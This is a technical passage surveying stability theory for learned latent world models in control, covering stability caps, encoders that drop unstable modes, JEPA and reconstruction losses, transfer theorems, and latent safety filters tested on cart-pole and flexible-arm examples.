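A stable linear model can, in principle, represent a contracting system exactly. Yi and Manchester (2021) prove this for continuous time in *On the Equivalence of Contraction and Koopman Approaches*, and Fan and colleagues prove a discrete-time version. The discrete-time version covers contracting systems whose step function f is invertible and has a Jacobian of norm below 1, with a limit on how fast the inverse of f can grow. On any closed, bounded region that trajectories never leave, such a system has an exact encoder into a Schur stable linear model. The model needs no more latent coordinates than the system has physical ones, and its transition matrix is the Jacobian of f at the resting point.

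Conversely, as noted earlier, an exact stable model implies a contracting system if the encoder meets certain conditions. If φ(f(x)) = Aφ(x) for all x, differentiating both sides gives

Φ(f(x))·J(x) = A·Φ(x)

where Φ is the Jacobian of the encoder and J that of the real system. A small physical gap v appears in the latent space as Φ(x)v, and A shrinks it in a suitable weighted length. Measuring physical gaps by their latent length therefore gives a contraction metric for the real system.

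This argument fails if Φ(x)v = 0 for some nonzero v, because the gap then has latent length zero and can grow without affecting the model. The proof therefore requires Φ to have full rank, which makes the encoder one-to-one locally but not necessarily globally. An encoder that drops an unstable direction violates this condition. The proof also requires fixed upper and lower limits on how much the encoder stretches small gaps. The encoder y = x⁻² − 1 meets these conditions for x between 0.1 and 10. The system contracts there in the encoder's distance, although a small gap near x = 0.1 at first grows in ordinary distance.

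Dadwal's limitation theorem characterises when a strictly stable reduced model cannot be exact. For one such obstruction, suppose the encoder shrinks distances by at most a factor c, so that |x − y| ≤ c·|φ(x) − φ(y)|. If the latent model is exact and its rollouts converge to one another, the real trajectories must too. A system with two resting positions, a cycle or a falling pole therefore has no exact strictly stable model with such an encoder.

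*Koopman operator theory* explains that, once actions are included, only systems with a particular structure have an exact linear model with a fixed matrix for the action. In one of its examples, the only nonlinear terms are the square and cube of a coordinate that halves at every step whatever the action does. The square and cube shrink to a quarter and an eighth of their value at each step, so adding them to the latent state makes the model linear. The exact model has five coordinates, and one of its eigenvalues is about 1.62, so any stability cap would make it wrong.

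*On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) adds that if a system has an exact finite-dimensional linear model, it has one whose latent state includes the physical state. That model's encoder has c = 1, so the model's transition can be Schur stable only if the real system contracts when no actions are applied.

*Learning Stable Models for Prediction and Control* (2020) explains that if the real system has an asymptotically stable resting point, a Koopman model that captures the dynamics there must be strictly stable. A stability cap is therefore correct for a model of a pendulum hanging down with friction, but wrong for a model of one balanced upright.

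### A capped model of an unstable plant

Control engineers call the system they want to control the plant. The simplest unstable plant has one state and one action:

x' = 1.2x + u

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. Suppose training gets the effect of the action exactly right, but the stability constraint caps the coefficient on x at 0.99. The best model training can produce is x' = 0.99x + u.

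Let the LQR cost be x² + ru² per step, where r sets the price of control effort. For a model x' = ax + u, the resulting feedback u = −Kx multiplies the state at each step by the closed-loop factor c = a − K, where c is the solution below 1 of

c + 1/c = (1 + a² + 1/r)/a

The table compares the controller from the capped model with the one from the true model at three values of r.

| r | K, capped model | Factor in the model | Factor on the plant | K, true model | Factor on the plant |
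|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.380 | 0.590 | 0.794 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 0.261 | 0.729 | 0.939 | 0.488 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.904 | 1.114 | 0.384 | 0.816 |

At r = 100, the capped model predicts that a deviation of 1 will shrink to 0.13 in 20 steps, but on the plant it grows to 8.7. Observing x at every step does not prevent this, because the controller's correction is always the same proportion of x, and that proportion is too small.

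The failure occurs because x decays without control in the capped model, so when the control penalty r is large, the optimal policy is to do very little. As r increases, the gain computed from the capped model tends to zero. The gain computed from the true model never falls below 1.2 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.367, because without enough control the plant diverges and the cost becomes infinite.

K is the same in both factors, so the factor on the plant equals the factor in the model plus 1.2 − 0.99 = 0.21. The controller from the capped model therefore stabilises the plant exactly when its factor in the model is below 0.79, which happens when r is below about 18. When r is small, the feedback is strong enough to compensate for the model error. At r = 1, the controller's objective value on the plant is only 8% above the minimum. At r = 10, it still stabilises the plant, but its objective value is about twice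 the minimum.

A validation set could easily fail to reveal the problem. The one-step error is 0.21·|x|, so it is at most about 0.002 on recordings of a plant that some other controller keeps within 0.01 of its target. The error becomes large only when x does, as it does once the new controller takes over. An uncapped least-squares fit would have recovered the coefficient 1.2, given clean data with enough variation in the actions. The second formula of Fan and colleagues would also allow this coefficient, since it requires only that some feedback can stabilise the model.

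### Chaos and exploding gradients

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which small gaps between trajectories grow. It is negative when nearby trajectories converge and positive in chaos. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out that a recurrent network that reconstructs a chaotic system must also have a positive exponent.

A model that can reproduce chaos is harder to train. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, show that the gradient of a long rollout contains the same products of Jacobians that define the Lyapunov exponent. For a network with a chaotic attractor, they prove that the gradients diverge as the rollout gets longer, for almost every initial state that leads to the attractor. Stability constraints prevent this divergence, but they also rule out chaos and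 multiple stable states. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead leave the network unconstrained and periodically replace its state with one derived from the data, at intervals based on the Lyapunov exponents, which stops the gradients from growing further.

They also prove that gradients stay bounded in networks that settle into a stable cycle. A strict contraction cap rules out self-sustained cycles even though they do not make gradients explode.

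### Certified finite horizons

A model of an expanding system can still have a guarantee, but only for a limited number of steps. The recursion e' ≤ κe + ε from the Lyapunov argument also holds for κ above 1. The table gives the number of steps for which it guarantees a rollout error of at most 1, starting from zero error.

| One-step error ε | κ = 0.95 | κ = 1 | κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
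| 0.01 | no limit | 100 | 16 |
| 0.001 | no limit | 1,000 | 29 |
| 0.0001 | no limit | 10,000 | 41 |

At κ = 1.2, making the model ten times more accurate extends the horizon by only about 13 steps, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives the same three regimes for models with a built-in symmetry, in which transforming the input, for example by rotating the scene, transforms the prediction in the same way. If the symmetry is only approximate, a small mismatch enters at every step. Along an expanding direction with Lyapunov exponent λ, the guaranteed horizon is roughly log(1/error)/λ. Along a neutral direction the mismatch accumulates linearly, and along a contracting one it levels off. The guarantee limits the difference between the model's error in a familiar situation and its error in the transformed version, so a model that predicts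 badly in the first will do about equally badly in the second.

The prediction horizon is reliable only if the Lyapunov exponent used to calculate it is accurate. Wang tested how well networks recover these exponents on Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic test system, with 40 variables arranged in a ring. A network with the ring's symmetry built in recovered all 40 exponents with an R² of 0.98 to 0.99. An ordinary network with the same training and data overestimated the largest exponent by a factor of about 3.4.

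Wang then used the two sets of exponents to decide when an agent with a fixed budget of observations should look at the system again. The same network made the forecasts in both cases. With the accurate exponents, a median of 10% of forecasts exceeded the allowed error. The inflated exponents made the agent observe too often and use up its budget, and the median rose to 63%. Recalibrating the ordinary network's horizon closed the gap but required additional data.

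A stability cap makes every Lyapunov exponent of the model negative by construction, whatever the real system does, so a prediction horizon computed from the model alone would be unlimited. Wang therefore compares the model's exponents with the rate at which held-out trajectories diverge. In pretrained versions of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a latent world model, the two agreed to within about 6% where the latent dynamics expanded. Where they contracted, the method did not certify a horizon. Wang also reports that the certified horizon helped decide when to take observations but did not improve short-horizon control.

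## Encoders trained jointly with the transition

A small deviation in the latent state implies a small deviation in the real state only if the encoder ensures this. In most world models the encoder is trained together with the transition, so a constraint on the transition also shapes the encoder. Training can then satisfy the constraint by rescaling the latent coordinates or by leaving the unstable part of the system out of them. In this section, the real system is linear, x' = Ax + Ba, its latent model is z' = Lz + Ha, and the encoder is a matrix E with z = Ex.

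### Rescaling to pass a norm cap

The matrix [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]], which can amplify a state 39-fold, satisfies a norm cap of 0.95 after the earlier rescaling, which divides the first coordinate by 1,000. A jointly trained encoder can apply the same rescaling, and the decoder can undo it. The decoded predictions still show the 39-fold growth because the amplification has moved into the decoder, where the cap does not apply.

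Every Schur stable matrix has such a rescaling. If the linear encoder and decoder are unconstrained, capping the norm therefore excludes no more models than capping the spectral radius.

The training loss may not penalize the change. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu point out in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that a loss on decoded predictions stays the same when any invertible matrix S changes the latent coordinates and the encoder, decoder and transition adjust to match. A loss on latent predictions does change, but not always in a helpful direction. In the example, the change makes it weight squared errors in the first coordinate a millionth as heavily. A steady latent error of 0.001 per step in that coordinate looks negligible, but it accumulates to 0.01 in the latent state and to 10 after decoding.

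Many models add a regulariser that pushes the encoded training states towards zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. This fixes the units, but the regulariser can do the rescaling by itself. Suppose the data come from a stable system in a steady state, driven by random actions that do not depend on the state. The latent state then has covariance I, the identity, both before and after a step, so I = LLᵀ + W, where L is the transition matrix and W is the covariance that the actions and noise add. Hence LLᵀ is at most I, so the norm of L is at most 1 without any cap. For the 39-fold amplifier with unit noise in each coordinate, the first coordinate varies about 70 times as much as the second, and the regulariser scales it down accordingly.

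Rescaling does not change errors or growth measured after decoding, which is another reason to tune the radius on decoded predictions, as Li and colleagues recommend.

### Dropping the mode that breaks the cap

If one coordinate has a growth factor of 1.2, an encoder can meet a cap of 0.95 by leaving that coordinate out of the latent state. Rescaling the coordinate would not work, because rescaling does not change eigenvalues.

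In this example, the real system has A = diag(1.2, 0.8), so x₁ grows by 20% per step and x₂ shrinks by 20%. The model learns the effect of the actions exactly, so actions add no error. The latent state is a single number, z = c·x₁ + s·x₂ with c² + s² = 1. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, so z also has variance 1 and no encoder can lower the loss by shrinking its output. The table gives the mean squared one-step error of the best transition factor for each encoder.

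| Share of the unstable coordinate, c² | Error, no cap | Error, cap of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.063 |

Without a cap, keeping only x₁ and keeping only x₂ are equally good, and an encoder that starts with more than half its weight on x₁ moves towards keeping it. With the cap, the error rises throughout the range from c² = 0 to c² = 1, so any mixture moves towards dropping x₁, which removes the instability from the latent state.

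The resulting model has no one-step error, and its transition factor of 0.8 passes every stability test, but the real x₁, which the controller never sees, grows more than a hundredfold in 26 steps.

The same conflict arises in any linear system. Let v be an unstable eigenvector, so Av = λv with |λ| > 1, and let the cap enforce ‖L‖ ≤ κ < 1.

1. If the real system starts at v, its next state is λv, which the encoder maps to λEv.
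2. The model predicts LEv, whose length is at most κ|Ev|.
3. The one-step error at v is therefore at least (|λ| − κ)·|Ev|.

A capped model can have a small error here only if |Ev| is small, which means the unstable mode barely affects the encoder's output. The encoder may shrink the mode to a thousandth of its natural scale, in which case the information is still present in principle, but sensor noise and model error can easily obscure it.

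### What a latent controller must be able to see

Toso, LeCun and colleagues, in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove exactly when feedback from the latent state can stabilise a linear system. They assume that feedback from the full state could do so, and that a sequence of observations determines the state. Under those assumptions, a controller that sees only the latent states can stabilise the system if and only if no nonzero vector v satisfies

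Av = λv, Ev = 0 and |λ| ≥ 1

This condition is detectability, which allows the encoder to drop only modes that decay by themselves. The proof that the condition is necessary uses only two starting states.

1. Suppose such a v exists. Start the system once at x and once at x + v. The encoder gives both starts the same latent state.
2. The controller therefore applies the same action to both, and the gap between them becomes λv. The encoder maps this gap to zero too.
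3. The same happens at every later step. After k steps the gap is λ^k·v, which never shrinks, so the two runs cannot both reach the target.

Conversely, if every invisible mode decays, the controller can simulate the real dynamics and correct the simulated state at each step using the difference between the predicted and actual latent states. The simulated state then converges to the true state, and ordinary feedback from it stabilises the system.

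The condition also applies to modes with |λ| = 1, such as the position of a cart. If the only camera is mounted on the cart and its view contains only the pole, the controller can keep the pole up but cannot bring the cart back to the middle of the track.

Detectability also allows the encoder to drop some unstable coordinates, because the controller can use memory. With A = [[1.2, 1], [0, 1.1]], the first coordinate alone is enough as a latent state, although both modes are unstable. The second coordinate affects the next value of the first, so a controller with memory can infer it from how the first changes. A fixed gain that multiplies only the current latent state, as in latent LQR, cannot use this information.

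### Why prediction losses can lose a mode

Toso and colleagues study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the encoding of the next observation without reconstructing the observation. If trained on prediction alone, the encoder could map every observation to the same latent state and predict perfectly. JEPAs therefore add an anti-collapse term, here SIGReg, which compares random one-dimensional projections of the latent states with a standard normal distribution.

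Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder that drops every unstable mode can still minimize this combination. They choose coordinates in which the unstable part of the state does not affect the stable part, and an encoder that keeps only the stable part. The next stable part then depends only on the current one and the action, so a linear transition predicts it with zero error. If the stable part is also normally distributed in the data, the encoder can scale it to a standard normal distribution, which minimizes the anti-collapse term too.

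This is an existence result. An encoder that keeps the unstable modes may reach the same minimum, and the proof does not establish which one training will find. Toso and colleagues therefore trained models on two small linear systems. The first has eigenvalues 1.25 and 0.85, and the model compresses its two coordinates into one latent coordinate. In the data, the starting deviation has a standard deviation of 0.01 along the unstable direction and 0.3 along the stable one, because a policy that avoids failures usually keeps the system near the balance point. The second is a cart-pole linearised at the upright position, and the model compresses its four physical coordinates into three latent ones. In both cases the learned unstable direction was far from the true one, and the latent LQR controller failed to stabilise the system.

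### Recovering the actions

To fix this, they train an extra network to reconstruct the actions taken over a short window from the latent states at its beginning and end. The network cannot do this if the encoder drops the directions in which actions move the system.

In a linear system with a fixed starting state, the final latent state varies only through ECa, where E is the encoder, a stacks the actions in the window, and C maps them to their combined effect on the final physical state. If a linear network recovers every action sequence exactly from the starting and final latent states, different sequences must give different values of ECa. The encoder therefore cannot map to zero any direction that actions can reach within the window. If those directions include all the unstable modes, the latent state is detectable.

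This condition is hard to meet for a system with a single force, such as the cart-pole. The linearised cart-pole has four modes, and a sequence of forces needs at least four steps to displace it along the falling mode alone, because the forces must cancel their own effect on the other three modes. Toso and colleagues use three-step windows in their experiments with images, so the theorem does not cover the falling mode of the linearised system there. A four-step window would cover it, but exact reconstruction would then need at least four latent coordinates, as many as the physical state has.

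A further theorem better explains why the method helps in practice. As the window grows, the directions that actions move most line up with the unstable modes. With eigenvalues of 1.25 and 0.85, a unit push along each mode grows to 7.5 along the unstable one and shrinks to 0.23 along the stable one after nine steps. Early actions are therefore easiest to detect in the unstable mode, and a network trained to recover them gains most from an encoder that preserves that mode. The proof assumes that no eigenvalue has absolute value 1, so it does not cover the cart's position and velocity.

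### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

Toso and colleagues then trained nonlinear models with 192 latent coordinates on three simulated tasks. The encoder received camera images and measured positions and velocities. On CartPole, a trial succeeded if the state was still close to upright after 300 control steps. The table shows results over ten trials for models trained with different losses. Latent LQR uses the learned transition linearised at the upright position. The sampling planner is the cross-entropy method, and the gradient planner improves its actions by gradient descent through the model.

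| Training losses | Latent LQR | Time near upright under LQR | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, actions | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, actions, SIGReg | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The large effect in the LQR columns is probably not due to the encoders losing the falling mode, because then the planners could not have balanced the pole either. Toso and colleagues conclude that the SIGReg models kept enough information for replanning but had poor linearisations near the balance point. A planner can still work with a poor linearisation because it corrects itself at every step, whereas LQR computes its gain directly from the linearisation.

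In an experiment without images, a model trained on action reconstruction reached 80% success under LQR when its transition was a transformer and 0% when it was a simpler network. The encoder received the complete measured physical state in both cases, so the difference came from how well the transition fitted the local dynamics.

Walker2D is a two-legged robot that needs constant correction to keep walking. A sampling planner chose its actions, starting the search from those of a trained policy. The planner moved the robot 14.43 metres on average when it used the real simulator as its model, 9.15 metres with the model trained on action reconstruction, and 0.66 and 0.06 metres with the two SIGReg models. The gait was worse with the best learned model than with the simulator, as the robot's torso ended at a height of 0.92 metres rather than 1.21. This is the strongest evidence for the method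 on a nonlinear task, because the SIGReg models did poorly even with replanning.

PointMaze, in which a point mass moves through a U-shaped maze, has no unstable mode. With the sampling planner, the model trained on one-step prediction and action reconstruction succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and a SIGReg model in 9 of 10. With LQR, they succeeded in 8 and 6 of 10. The two models therefore differed by only one or two trials with each planner.

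Action reconstruction cannot restore what a frozen encoder has already lost or distorted. Toso and colleagues also trained a small network on top of two pretrained vision networks, iBOT and DINOv2. Multi-step prediction and action reconstruction gave 100% LQR success on CartPole with iBOT, but no training loss produced a working LQR controller with DINOv2. Near the upright position, DINOv2 magnified small physical movements 22 to 26 times, while iBOT changed them by less than 12%. All the models used a single random seed, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

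### When a latent gain works on the real system

Detectability guarantees that some controller can stabilise the system from the latent states. It does not guarantee that an engineer can compute one from the learned model. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu make this criticism of the action-reconstruction theorem and give conditions under which the computation works for linear systems:

1. The encoder is detectable.
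2. If the encoder maps a state to zero, it also maps the next state to zero when no action is applied.
3. No latent coordinate is a combination of the others.

Condition 2 holds exactly when the next latent state depends only on the current latent state and the action. There are then matrices L and H with EA = LE and H = EB. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu prove that a gain K then stabilises the latent model if and only if KE stabilises the real system. The latent part of the state affects the hidden part, but the hidden part does not affect the latent part, so the two can be analysed separately. The latent part evolves under L + HK, and the hidden part decays because of condition 1.

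They also give an example in which only condition 2 fails. Two coordinates of the real system follow x₂' = 0.5x₃ + a and x₃' = 0.5x₂, which is stable without control. The encoder keeps x₂ and drops x₃, and the model learns x₂' = a. The feedback a = 0.9x₂ then gives a decay factor of 0.9 in the model. In the real system, x₂ also affects itself through x₃, so the state grows by about 12% per step. The model kept every unstable mode, but a controller that was stable in the model made a stable part of the real system unstable. An engineer would be unlikely to choose this gain, since applying no control works better, but the example rules out a guarantee for all gains.

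An encoder can satisfy all three conditions only if the latent state has at least as many coordinates as the system has modes with |λ| ≥ 1. If every stable mode belongs to an oscillating pair, the number of coordinates beyond that minimum must also be even, because the encoder must keep or drop both members of a pair together.

### Reconstructing the state over many steps

Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu compare two kinds of loss. A forward loss compares latent rollouts with the encodings of the true states, while a backward loss decodes the latent rollouts and compares them with the true states. Both come with a regulariser that keeps the encoder well scaled.

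Like the JEPA objective, the forward loss can be minimised by an encoder that drops an unstable mode, and longer rollouts do not prevent this. If EA = LE holds exactly, then EA^k = L^kE for every k, so L predicts the latent states perfectly at every horizon even if E has dropped an unstable mode. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu prove that, apart from a few combinations of dimensions and eigenvalues, such minimisers exist even when the latent state has enough dimensions for all the unstable modes. No gain that acts on the latent states of such an encoder can stabilise the real system.

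The backward loss penalises the omission because the decoder has to reconstruct the missing coordinate, which grows. In the system with A = diag(1.2, 0.8), again with variance 1 in each starting coordinate but now without actions, an encoder that keeps x₁ loses x₂, whose squared values add up to at most 2.8 over any horizon. If the encoder keeps x₂ instead, the squared values of the lost coordinate add up to 123 over ten steps. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu prove more generally that the squared misalignment between the encoder and the unstable modes is at most a constant divided by the horizon T. They also prove that, with a long enough horizon and enough weight on the other two losses, the learned model yields a working controller for the real system. Their proof covers the gain that minimises the worst amplification of disturbances in the latent loop, among gains up to a fixed size.

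The proof assumes starting states that vary equally in all directions, but states recorded near an unstable equilibrium seldom do. If x₁ starts with a standard deviation of 0.01 and x₂ with 0.3, as in the small linear example of Toso and colleagues, dropping x₁ gives a lower backward loss for horizons shorter than 19 steps.

Even with equal variances, one-step reconstruction does not ensure that a gain that stabilises the learned model also stabilises the real system. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu consider A = [[λᵤ, η], [0, λₛ]], where λᵤ is above 1, λₛ is stable, and a large η makes the matrix strongly non-normal. When η is large enough, no gain stabilises both. The proof uses a comparison model that fits a single step fairly well but whose latent state grows by a factor of √η per step, so the real system's transient growth appears in the model as lasting instability. With η = 100, the model's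 state grows tenfold per step, while the real unstable mode may grow by only 20%. A gain strong enough to stabilise the model would be far too strong for the real system.

In theory the horizon needed grows with the eighth power of η, but in their numerical example two steps were enough.

Capping the transition weakens the benefit of reconstruction but does not remove it. In the system with A = diag(1.2, 0.8), a model with its transition capped at 0.95 still has a lower total squared error over ten steps if it keeps x₁ (about 50) than if it drops it (123). The best decoder then multiplies the latent state by 3.3 to compensate for growth that the transition cannot produce. The latent state includes the unstable coordinate, but the transition predicts that it decays, so a controller built on that prediction reacts too weakly, as in the earlier example of a capped model of an unstable plant.

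### The flexible arm

To test these results, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu simulated a flexible arm that has to stand upright, modelled as a chain of 20 short rigid sections joined by springs. Its state has 40 dimensions. At the upright position only one mode is unstable, a bending motion that grows by about 13% every 0.05 seconds. They trained two nonlinear latent models on 2,000 two-second recordings, one with the backward loss and one with the forward loss, and computed an LQR gain from each model's linearisation.

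The model trained with the backward loss had an unstable eigenvalue almost identical to the real one. Its controller brought the arm upright from a start with its tip 70 centimetres to the side. The model trained with the forward loss had only stable eigenvalues, and the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

They repeated the comparison with linear models of the linearised arm, using four latent coordinates, five regularisers and eight random starts for each. The table shows how many models out of 40 had an LQR gain that stabilised the linearised arm.

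| Horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 40 |
| Forward loss | 0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The backward loss needed a horizon of 20 steps, or one second. Almost all the successes of the forward loss came from one regulariser, SIGReg applied to all states along the recordings, which is also the usual practice in JEPAs. These successes do not contradict the theorem, which shows only that bad minimisers exist, but they depended on the choice of regulariser and its weight.

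Ranking the models by latent prediction quality gave the wrong order for control. With one of the regularisers and a horizon of 40 steps, the mismatch between EA and LE was about 800 times smaller for the model trained with the forward loss than for the one trained with the backward loss, but the forward-loss model could not keep the arm up.

Long horizons cause problems when the real system is nonlinear. In small-deviation recordings of the nonlinear arm, 47% of the arms fell within 40 steps. Linear latent models trained on those recordings still encoded the unstable mode, but their transitions fitted the falls badly, and only one model in five stabilised the linearised arm. Nonlinear latent models succeeded on all five data sets.

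Training may also fail to find the minimiser that the theorem describes. For a linearised arm with three unstable modes, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu initialised L as a random orthogonal matrix, whose eigenvalues all have absolute value 1. None of 320 training runs captured all three modes. When they initialised L at 1.2 times the identity and held it there for 500 steps, all 320 runs did. A latent coordinate lined up with an unstable mode only if its eigenvalue stayed real and near or above that mode's growth factor early in training. They did not test stability constraints, but capping the absolute values of L's eigenvalues below 1 would rule out the initialisation that worked.

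### A stable spectrum can hide an instability

If a linear system with transition matrix A has an exact latent model, the encoder E and latent transition L satisfy EA = LE. For any unstable eigenvector v of A with eigenvalue λ, L(Ev) = λ(Ev), so either λ is an eigenvalue of L or Ev is zero. If every eigenvalue of L is inside the unit circle, the encoder must therefore map every such v to zero, and the latent state does not depend on the system's unstable modes.

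The real system's growth factor is often easy to calculate or measure. The linearised cart-pole of Toso and colleagues has an unstable eigenvalue of about 1.097 per 0.02-second step, so an accurate latent model should have an eigenvalue near that value at the upright position. A model without one either omits the fall or predicts it wrongly, and its controller is unsafe in both cases.

Koopman Dreamer caps its linear core at 0.95 on the control benchmarks and still does well on the cart-pole. Its decoder must return positions and velocities, and its action terms and random variables can produce growth that the core cannot. The eigenvalues of the core alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the model represents a falling pole, so the check has to cover the complete transition.

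Monitoring the latent state during operation cannot replace the check. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with an observed coordinate that depends only on the action and a hidden coordinate that grows by itself. Although the latent model is exact, two runs that differ only in the hidden coordinate produce identical latent states and actions forever, while one stays safe and the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions can therefore tell them apart. Only a different encoder, or a signal that bypasses the encoder, can reveal the difference.

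If the hidden coordinate contracts instead, the uncertainty about it stays bounded, and Mootz and colleagues show that a finite safety margin can cover it. This extends the idea of detectability to nonlinear systems. They also estimated their safety bound for learned cart-pole encoders. The variation in safety among states with the same latent state indicated for which encoders the bound was informative, but the latent model's error did not.

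Safety labels can help an encoder keep the information that matters, depending on where they are used in training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three options: training a classifier on top of a frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. If a safe state and an unsafe state share one latent state, a classifier on the frozen model must classify them the same way, which is the same limitation DINOv2 has in the CartPole experiments.

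The stabilisation proofs in this section concern linear systems, which describe a robot only near a balance point. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu also assume that the encoder receives the complete physical state, and both studies analyse exact minimisers of their losses, which training may not reach. Even a nonlinear model fails near the balance point if its linearisation hides an unstable mode, whatever it does elsewhere. If the linearisation keeps every unstable mode, there is still no guarantee for large deviations.

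## From a stable latent model to a stable controlled system

An encoder that keeps every unstable mode makes it possible to stabilise the real system, but engineers still compute the controller from an approximate model. Even if that controller provably stabilises the latent loop, the robot runs in the deployed loop, where real physics replaces the learned transition. The proof is therefore useful only to the extent that the two loops agree at every state the robot visits.

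### The transfer theorem

Lutkus and colleagues make this dependence exact. Write F(x) for the physical state one step after x when the controller acts on E(x), and G(z) for the next state of the latent loop. Fix a region of physical states around the target x = 0, with E(0) = 0. The theorem uses three numbers:

- The conjugacy error γ is the largest distance between E(F(x)) and G(E(x)) over the region. It is a one-step error with the controller in the loop, at the worst state instead of on average.
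- The decay factor ρ, here not a spectral radius, is a number below 1 such that V(G(z)) ≤ ρV(z), where V is a Lyapunov function for the latent loop.
- The Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply V can change. If two latent states lie a distance d apart, their values of V differ by at most L·d.

The proof follows V(E(x)) along the real trajectory.

1. E(F(x)) lies within γ of G(E(x)), so V(E(F(x))) ≤ V(G(E(x))) + Lγ.
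2. The latent loop shrinks V, so V(E(F(x))) ≤ ρV(E(x)) + Lγ.
3. Suppose V(E(x)) ≤ v for some v ≥ Lγ/(1 − ρ). By step 2, the next value is at most ρv + Lγ ≤ v, so V(E(x)) stays at or below v. The region must contain every state with V(E(x)) ≤ v, because steps 1 and 2 hold only there.
4. Applying step 2 repeatedly gives V(E(x_t)) ≤ ρ^t·V(E(x_0)) + Lγ/(1 − ρ).

The robot therefore approaches the set where V(E(x)) ≤ Lγ/(1 − ρ), but the theorem doesn't describe how it moves inside that set. The recursion is the same one that bounded rollout errors, with ρ in place of κ and Lγ in place of ε. Here it applies to the physical system under feedback, and it includes no rollout error because the encoder supplies a fresh latent state at every step.

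### The cart-pole numbers

To apply the theorem, Lutkus and colleagues computed an LQR gain from their cart-pole model with two latent coordinates. They then trained a network V on trajectories of the latent loop, with a penalty at every step where V failed to fall to 85% of its previous value. Their estimates were L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, which give

Lγ/(1 − ρ) = 25.60 × 0.0183 / 0.15 ≈ 3.12

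The paper gives 3.13, probably because it used unrounded inputs. The largest v that step 3 allows is 6.71. V has no physical unit, so these two numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. The theorem guarantees that from any start with V(E(x)) up to 6.71, V(E(x)) falls to about half of 6.71.

The margin is small. If γ were above 0.039, roughly twice the estimate, the limit would exceed 6.71 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The same would happen if ρ were above 0.93 with the other numbers unchanged. The limit is conservative partly because step 1 multiplies the largest error by the steepest slope of V, although the two may occur at different states. When Lutkus and colleagues computed the largest difference between V(E(F(x))) and V(G(E(x))) directly, the limit fell to 1.93.

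In simulation, the cart-pole's trajectories converged from a far larger set of starting states than the theorem covers. They also reached a far smaller set than it guarantees and went on to the target itself, likely because the model is more accurate near the target than at the worst state in the region. Lutkus and colleagues also report that training on multi-step predictions was critical for a low one-step conjugacy error, and that it was hard to keep the model accurate over a large region.

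### Why the bound limits E(x) and not x

The theorem bounds V(E(x)), and therefore the size of the latent state. Because E maps four physical coordinates to two latent ones, the state near the target can move in at least two independent directions without changing E(x) to first order. Lutkus and colleagues plotted the set where E(x) = 0 and found that the cart-pole could be anywhere on it and still satisfy the theorem. The simulated trajectories still moved along this set to the target, but the proof doesn't explain why.

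Mootz and colleagues give a case in which the state does not return. Their encoder for another simulated cart-pole keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which without friction evolve independently of the cart's position and velocity. A latent model can therefore be exact, with γ = 0, and a controller that acts only on the angle and angular velocity can hold the pole up. Two runs started with a tilt of 0.1 radians, one with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and the other with it 1.5 metres off-centre and moving at 0.5 metres per second. Their latent states were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

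Dadwal's version of the transfer excludes such cases by assuming a bi-Lipschitz encoder, one that stretches or shrinks distances by no more than fixed factors. If a > 0 is the smallest of these factors, then

a·|x − y| ≤ |E(x) − E(y)|

for all physical states x and y. Setting y = 0 gives |x| ≤ |E(x)|/a, so a small latent state implies a small physical one. The size of a matters as well. The V of Lutkus and colleagues contains the term 0.1·|z|², which by itself turns the limit of 3.12 into |z| ≤ 5.6. Even with a = 1, that would allow the pole to be 5.6 radians from upright, almost a full turn. The trained part of V may narrow this, but only a separate check would show by how much.

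No continuous encoder from four coordinates to two can satisfy this inequality on a whole region of physical states, because a continuous one-to-one map cannot reduce the dimension of a region. The inequality can hold only on a lower-dimensional surface, so the proof must also show why the real state stays near that surface.

In *Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics*, Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026) build such a surface into their model. They study mechanical systems with many degrees of freedom, such as soft robots, and learn a small latent model that also obeys the laws of mechanics. By construction, decoding a latent state and encoding the result returns exactly the same latent state. The decoder's outputs therefore form a surface of physical states, and Friedl and colleagues treat the errors from projecting the real state onto it as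 disturbances. For systems with an independent actuator for every degree of freedom, they prove a local, exponential form of input-to-state stability for the tracking error. They tested the controllers on a simulated pendulum and on a soft puppet moved by a humanoid robot.

### Lossy encoders in safety filters

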